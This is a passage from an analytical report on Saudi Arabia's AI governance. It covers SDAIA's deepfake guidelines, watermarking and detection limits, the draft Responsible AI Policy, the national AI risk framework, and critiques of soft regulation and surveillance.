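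SDAIA proposes that *regulators* give priority to deepfakes in finance and politics and those that impersonate people, and allow more freedom for educational and other low-risk material. It also proposes independent audits, formal approval before a deepfake technology goes on sale, and penalties that reflect the severity of the misuse, the intent behind it and whether it is repeated. Guidelines cannot create those penalties or stop a company from selling an unapproved product, so these measures depend on regulators' existing powers or on new law.

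*Consumers* should first consider a message's source and context, then look for signs such as odd blinking, inconsistent lighting or speech that doesn't match the lips, and finally check the content with detection or provenance tools. SDAIA names two detectors, Deepware Scanner and Sensity AI. Victims should save the evidence, tell the platform, and report the matter through the Kollona Amn app or to the Interior Ministry's cybercrime unit. In cases of financial fraud, they should also inform the central bank.

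### Example: an advertiser clones an actor's voice

Suppose a Riyadh advertising agency wants to clone an actor's voice for a telephone company's campaign. The agency has recordings from an earlier job, but permission to use them is not explicit consent to build a synthetic voice.

A careful agreement would specify the product, the languages, the length of the campaign, who may use the voice, and whether the actor can approve each script. Script approval matters because a voice clone can produce lines the actor would have refused to read. The agency should keep the signed agreement with a log of what it generated. The PDPL also applies to the recordings.

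When choosing a supplier, the agency should find out whether the supplier will use the recordings to train other models, refuse permission for that, and agree on when the supplier will delete both the recordings and the cloned voice. If the actor later objects, deleting a separate voice file is much easier than removing the voice from a general model.

Marking the advertisement is harder because the radio spot cannot carry a visible label, as the online video can. A spoken disclosure would be the closest equivalent. The agency could also add an inaudible watermark, such as the embedded sound snippets or altered echo suggested in SDAIA's guideline for the public. The advice to distribute only through secure, controlled channels makes little sense for an advertisement meant to reach as many people as possible. The agency could instead publish the authentic version on its own site and tightly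 control the master file and the cloned voice.

If the actor refused and the agency cloned the voice anyway, the agency would mainly risk a PDPL fine for using the recordings without consent, or a claim for damages. If the agency hired a human impersonator and used none of the actor's recordings, the case under the PDPL would be much weaker.

### How far watermarks and detection can help

SDAIA's watermarking advice works best for people who intend to be honest. An advertising agency, for example, has a reputation and a client to protect, and would gain little by removing its own label. A fraudster can crop out a visible mark or edit over it. An invisible watermark consists of small changes to an image or sound that software can recognise. It has to survive compression, cropping and re-recording, as well as deliberate attempts to erase it. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own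 computer may also be able to switch off watermarking. A watermark can therefore help identify synthetic content, but content without one may still be synthetic.

"Tamper-resistant" is also hard to apply without a test. Arab News mentions no level of compression or editing that a watermark must survive, so a creator has no clear way to know whether a product complies.

SDAIA points regulators to the provenance standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose system attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. This record can help a newspaper prove that a photograph is its own. But a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and a platform that re-encodes uploads may remove it, so the system depends on support at every step from the camera to the viewer's screen.

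The visual signs that SDAIA recommends looking for will help people spot crude fakes, but generators keep improving, and visual signs are no help on a phone call. SDAIA itself expects near-perfect voice scams and entirely fabricated meetings.

Automated detectors can also produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, and one clip in a hundred is fake. Out of 10,000 clips, it would correctly flag 90 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine clips, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. If a bank used the same tool only on calls that were already suspicious, half of them fake, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. Detectors are therefore better suited to investigating a particular suspicion than to screening everything on a social network. Error rates also change as new generators appear, so a tool's past results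 may not hold for newer fakes.

In its guideline for the public, SDAIA recommends teaching people to verify requests for data through another trusted channel. This is the most dependable advice because it doesn't rely on detecting the fake. For example, an employee who gets an urgent payment request on a video call can hang up and call the executive on a known number. That works however good the fake is, as long as the company lets employees delay a payment while they check.

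### The 2026 AI principles for the media

In 2026 Saudi Arabia issued separate AI principles for the media. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Sets National AI Rules for Media, Targeting Deepfakes and Misinformation*, the Ministry of Media developed them with SDAIA for media organisations, content creators and platforms. The article places their launch at a 2024 forum, which looks like an error. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's emerging approach to AI governance in media* says the framework followed announcements by the media minister, Salman Al Dossary, at the fifth Saudi Media Forum earlier in 2026.

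Their call for disclosure of synthetic content could cover the undisclosed synthetic presenters that the Anti-Cyber Crime Law may not reach.

It is unclear whether the principles are binding. Their title suggests guidance, and a call for disclosure does not by itself create a fine for failing to disclose. A media regulator could make disclosure compulsory, at least for the organisations it licenses, by writing it into licence conditions or regulations. Enforcing that requirement against an anonymous account abroad would be much harder.

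## Whether the guidance binds, and how analysts judge it

A private company does not break the law merely by ignoring SDAIA's AI guidance. Meenagh and colleagues conclude this about the AI Ethics Principles, and CMS concludes it about SDAIA's AI guidance in general. Any fine would therefore have to come from a separate law, such as the PDPL.

### Indirect routes to a legal duty

Ignoring SDAIA's guidance can lead most directly to penalties when the same conduct also breaks a binding law. Besides the PDPL and the Anti-Cyber Crime Law, Meenagh and colleagues point to copyright law, under which an AI developer who used protected material unlawfully could face a fine or temporary closure. The maximum fine they give, 250,000 riyals, comes from the law that the new Copyright Law replaced in August 2026. They also mention a 2022 draft consumer protection law, under which a business that failed to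 tell customers about its use of AI might be fined up to 100,000 riyals.

Contracts could also make the principles binding. If a ministry wrote them into a tender, the winning supplier would have a contractual duty to follow them. Gowling WLG suggests a similar use for SDAIA's newer risk management framework, saying companies can use it to divide risk in contracts and to vet technology before buying it. Because this needs no new law, contracts may be how SDAIA's guidance first binds many private firms.

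Sector regulators could also turn the guidance into rules, but their own recent AI texts are cautious. In July 2026 the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, which regulates telecoms, published a guide to AI adoption for technology companies. It calls the guide advisory and non-binding, and reminds companies that they are still responsible for complying with existing laws. The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) took comments until 5 August on its draft *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines*, which cover governance, defence, resilience and third parties. The draft's stated purpose is to ensure that cybersecurity requirements for AI are implemented, which is firmer than ordinary advice. The NCA also already has binding controls and a table of fines.

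A court could also use the guidance to judge an organization's conduct. If a hospital's AI triage system sent a seriously ill patient home and the family sued, SDAIA's published method for assessing AI risks would be an obvious benchmark for deciding whether the hospital was careless. Gowling WLG expects the framework's accountability principles to shape future decisions on enforcement and liability.

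For now these routes are mostly theoretical. No Saudi court, regulator or government buyer appears to have penalised anyone for departing from SDAIA's AI guidance in a published case, and the PDPL violations that SDAIA has announced are ordinary data protection failures. Saudi authorities publish few details of such decisions, so there may be unreported cases.

### The draft Responsible AI Policy

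In April 2026, SDAIA opened a consultation on a draft policy that would give it much more direct control. SDAIA said it wanted a preventive approach and clearer responsibilities, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft*. The draft covers government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom.

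SDAIA would sort AI systems into four risk tiers (critical, high, limited, and minimal or negligible) and publish a register listing each system's tier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible Artificial*. No one could release a critical-risk system, and a high-risk system could be released only after SDAIA had received and accredited its safety reports and technical test results. This would fill the largest gap in the 2023 text, which calls for conformity assessments without naming an assessor.

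| | AI Ethics Principles (2023) | Draft Responsible AI Policy (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Optional | Compulsory for private developers, operators and deployers, in phases |
| Choice of risk tier | Usually left to the organisation | SDAIA's public register |
| High-risk systems | Conformity assessments, no named assessor | No release before SDAIA accredits reports and tests |
| Recognition | Badges | Ethics labels |
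| SDAIA's response to violations | No specific power | Suspension orders and "deterrent measures" |

Digital Policy Alert reports that private entities that develop, operate or deploy AI would have to apply for registration and renew their certificate every year. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and for entities in high-risk sectors. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) instead says that certain AI applications would be registered. The two accounts are compatible if companies register themselves and SDAIA lists their systems, but the difference matters to a firm with many models, which might need one registration or several.

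Each organisation would have an AI office to monitor compliance and report to SDAIA, a system evaluator to carry out periodic reviews, and one or more "protection representatives" to watch the systems and apply safeguards. Digital Policy Alert also mentions staff training, records of each system's life cycle, and measures to protect children. Organisations would have to monitor their systems continuously and send SDAIA periodic safety reports on high-risk ones, including any incidents and how they responded. Access Partnership also lists audits for high-risk systems, ethics labels tied to how mature an organisation's compliance is, and a regulatory sandbox where companies could test and certify products under controlled conditions.

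Under the 2023 principles, the bank with the loan-scoring model could choose its own tier, assess itself and launch. Under the draft, it would probably be in the first group to register because it is a large company. If SDAIA classed loan scoring as high-risk, the bank could not launch until SDAIA had accredited its test results, so its timetable would depend partly on SDAIA's speed. A small lender might have more time to prepare, but the customers it refused would have less protection in the meantime.

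The watermark rule would be the hardest to apply as written. Digital Policy Alert reports that developers would have to embed tamper-resistant watermarks in *all* AI outputs. That is feasible for images, video and audio. Text is harder. A developer can hide a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, but a short answer has too few words to carry it and a paraphrase can destroy it. A loan score or a spam filter's decision to move an email has nowhere to put a watermark. SDAIA would have to limit the rule to generated media or accept some other record, such as a log entry, for everything else.

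The draft would also have developers build interpretable features into their models, so that users can understand how the models reach decisions. A Riyadh startup that rents a foreign company's language model over the internet could add explanations to its own product, but only the foreign developer could build such features into the model. SDAIA would have limited means of compelling that developer if it had no presence in the kingdom.

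#### Status and penalties

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that SDAIA has adopted the draft or published a revised version. At the start of the month, Digital Policy Alert still listed the consultation responses as being processed. The OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), an entry added to its policy database in September, gives the status as "proposed or under development".

The same entry marks the policy as binding, which probably reflects what SDAIA intends. It also says the policy should become more enforceable as supporting regulations and standards follow, which suggests the policy alone would not be enough. The entry deserves some caution because it lists early results from a policy it classes as a proposal. Access Partnership gives a safer description, of a shift from broad principles to operational requirements without an AI law arriving "overnight".

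No published summary of the draft specifies a fine. SDAIA could suspend critical-risk and high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that do not comply, which could range from a public warning to exclusion from government contracts. SDAIA would probably need a statute to impose fines, because fines under the PDPL are based on one. Suspension may matter more to a large company, since a bank, for example, can more easily pay a fine of a few million riyals than stop using the system that approves its loans.

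### The National AI Risk Management Framework

According to Digital Policy Alert, SDAIA adopted the National AI Risk Management Framework on 14 July 2026, while the draft policy was pending. This separate text covers how government and private organisations should assess their own systems. Gowling WLG says it is aimed at developers, at operators, and at policymakers who need to check whether existing rules are adequate.

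Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* describes four phases, while Gowling WLG counts five because it separates identifying risks from assessing them. The steps are the same:

1. **Context and scope.** The organisation describes what the system is for, who will use it, what data goes in and out, and where a human has to check it.
2. **Identification and assessment.** It lists the risks, then scores each one.
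3. **Treatment.** It avoids the risk, reduces it, transfers part of it through a contract or insurance, or accepts it. Each safeguard gets an owner and a deadline, and someone formally decides whether to approve, limit or stop the system.
4. **Monitoring and review.** It watches for errors and changes in performance, records incidents, and reassesses the system when the data, the model or its use changes.

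The seven categories of risk are bias, discrimination and harm; privacy and security; misinformation; harmful use; human-machine interaction, including relying too much on a system; socioeconomic and environmental effects; and safety and limitations.

To score a risk, the organisation multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 4. A likelihood of 1 means less than a 1% chance per year, 2 means 1–10%, 3 means 10–50%, and 4 means 50% or more. Impact runs from 1 (low) to 4 (catastrophic), and the catastrophic level covers threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data. Scores of 1–2 are low, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high, and 16 catastrophic.

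This arithmetic has some odd results. A hospital chatbot with a 40% chance each year of leaking its patients' records scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is only "high", because the top band is only for catastrophes with at least a 50% chance of happening within a year. If the chance of a leak were below 1%, the score would be 4, the same as for a trivial fault that happens most years. A hospital that set priorities by score alone could give the rare leak and the trivial fault the same priority, although the framework allows judgement in choosing how to treat each risk.

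The formula also has no term for uncertainty, even though SDAIA's definition of risk includes uncertainty about how a model will behave. Gowling WLG regards this uncertainty as what distinguishes AI risk from ordinary operational risk. A well-tested model and a poorly understood one could get the same score unless the assessor rates the second as more likely to fail.

SDAIA's worked example is a government agency that uses a language model to help staff draft internal reports. The system runs on internal or approved government infrastructure and handles no sensitive or classified information, and a person reviews everything it writes. SDAIA still identifies eight risks and rates them all medium. The example is a useful demonstration of the method, but it also suggests that the medium band is very wide. If a carefully restricted drafting tool belongs there, an organisation will need more than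 the rating to decide which of its systems deserve attention.

The framework is guidance. Akhbaar24 calls it an advisory reference, and SDAIA presented it as a "guiding methodology" to more than 150 specialists from 45 organisations, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). However, *Saudi Arabia ICT*, an undated trade note from the US International Trade Administration, says a consultation draft set out compliance requirements for developers and deployers. SDAIA may have softened the text afterwards, or the note may have used "requirements" loosely. The framework could still become compulsory in practice if SDAIA asks for risk assessments in this format when companies register under the Responsible AI Policy.

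SDAIA has not explained how the framework's four levels relate to the four tiers of the draft policy. The framework scores individual risks and the draft classifies whole systems, so a system with one high risk and seven medium ones has no obvious tier.

### SDAIA's case for its approach

SDAIA made its case most fully in September 2026, at a forum on AI ethics that UNESCO organised in Riyadh. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, warned that handing important decisions to AI systems without adequate controls would be risky. He said the aim was for governance to keep pace with innovation without slowing it, and to preserve the human role, the business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported. One of SDAIA's senior advisers said the kingdom had developed more than twelve tools for governing AI, according to the newspaper's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

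SDAIA's record gives some support to the argument that guidance can be produced faster than law. SDAIA took about a year to finalize the draft AI Ethics Principles and about eight months to finalize the draft Deepfakes Guidelines, while the PDPL took three years to go from royal decree to full enforcement. Guidance is also easier to revise when the technology changes. But publishing guidance quickly does not mean that people will act on it quickly, and the Deepfakes Guidelines attracted little attention for a year after SDAIA finished them.

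Flexibility is the other practical advantage. Gowling WLG notes that the risk management framework sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. A small firm and a ministry can therefore adapt the same method, which should stay useful as models change. But the lack of benchmarks and testing rules also gives outsiders little basis for saying that either has applied the method badly.

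SDAIA also stresses that its work fits international norms. Alghamdi told the UNESCO forum that concerns about the pace of AI called for building on UNESCO's principles, Al Yaum reported. *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* (Hassan, 2026) reports that he also urged countries to put shared principles into practice. SDAIA's spokesman said that the kingdom began work on its principles in 2021, the year UNESCO adopted its own, and issued them in 2022, Al Eqtisadiah reported. The 2022 document was the consultation draft, but the claim to have moved early is fair.

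CMS agrees that the content is similar to the OECD's principles. It notes that SDAIA cites American and international risk management standards as examples organisations may use, but that Saudi Arabia has not formally adopted any of these standards. Multinationals can therefore reuse much of their compliance work from elsewhere, but the similarity gives people harmed by AI systems in Saudi Arabia no enforceable rights.

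### Vagueness and weak enforcement

Lawyers' complaints about the AI Ethics Principles mostly concern wording, such as passages that make compliance seem obligatory in one place and optional in another. The principles also lack penalties, so a company that spends money on fairness tests gains little over a competitor that only announces its support for fairness, unless customers or regulators can tell the two apart.

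In *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), Mohammad Rashed Albous, Odeh Al-Jayyousi and Melodena Stephens analysed the national AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies and related policies published between 2018 and 2024. They found that all six relied on "soft regulation", meaning strategies and ethical principles rather than binding rules. They think this encourages rapid innovation but makes it doubtful whether anyone can enforce the ethical standards. They also warn of "ethicswashing", in which an organisation uses ethical language to look responsible without changing what it does.

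The study's method is suited to identifying what governments have promised. It cannot show whether Saudi companies follow the guidance, which would take interviews, audits or tests of real systems. The study also predates the draft Responsible AI Policy, which addresses part of the criticism. If SDAIA adopts the draft with its release controls intact, "soft regulation" will no longer accurately describe how the kingdom treats high-risk AI.

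SDAIA could reply that while many organisations are still learning to use AI, strict rules would be premature, and badges and training will do more than fines. That argument is reasonable for a small firm with a customer service chatbot, but less convincing for systems that affect people's health, credit or freedom, whose higher stakes SDAIA already recognises in its own tiers.

### One body that promotes and polices AI

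If SDAIA adopts both the Responsible AI Policy and its draft AI-First Policy, it will both press ministries to use more AI and decide whether their high-risk systems are safe to release. A strict safety decision could slow the adoption that SDAIA is supposed to deliver. SDAIA also runs government systems itself, and published accounts of the draft mention no outside body that would review them. The registration duty applies only to private entities.

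SDAIA has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own products, though there are arguments for combining the roles. It has technical staff whom a new regulator would struggle to recruit, and it knows from experience where government systems fail. Akhbaar24 reported that the AI-First draft refers to governance and responsible use. Other regulators also keep their powers over finance, health care and cybersecurity, so SDAIA is not the only check. These points don't remove the conflict, but an independent assessor for SDAIA's products, or a right of appeal to an outside body, would deal with it without splitting the authority in two.

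### Surveillance and speech

Human rights organisations seem to have written far more about how the Saudi state uses technology and punishes speech than about SDAIA's AI guidance. In 2019 Human Rights Watch criticised Absher, a government services app, for letting men control whether women under their guardianship could travel. In 2023 it reported that a court had sentenced a retired teacher to death over posts on X and activity on YouTube. An appeals court later replaced the sentence with 30 years in prison. These criticisms concern the state's laws and conduct, so better drafting of SDAIA's guidance would not resolve them.

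The AI Ethics Principles discourage mass surveillance and apply to public bodies. Since 2023 they have had no general exemption for public safety, so on paper they cover a police face recognition system. But they carry no penalties, and the PDPL's consent rule has an exception for security purposes. Security officials also sit on SDAIA's board, so SDAIA is unlikely to criticize such a system.

The draft Responsible AI Policy could affect speech more directly. Its watermarks are supposed to make AI outputs traceable, and Access Partnership lists content moderation among the policy's requirements. A watermark that identified only the model would help viewers recognise a fake but reveal little about who made it. If it also identified the user's account, the authorities could use it to find someone who made a satirical video of a minister. SDAIA could reduce that risk by barring personal identifiers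 from watermarks in the final policy.
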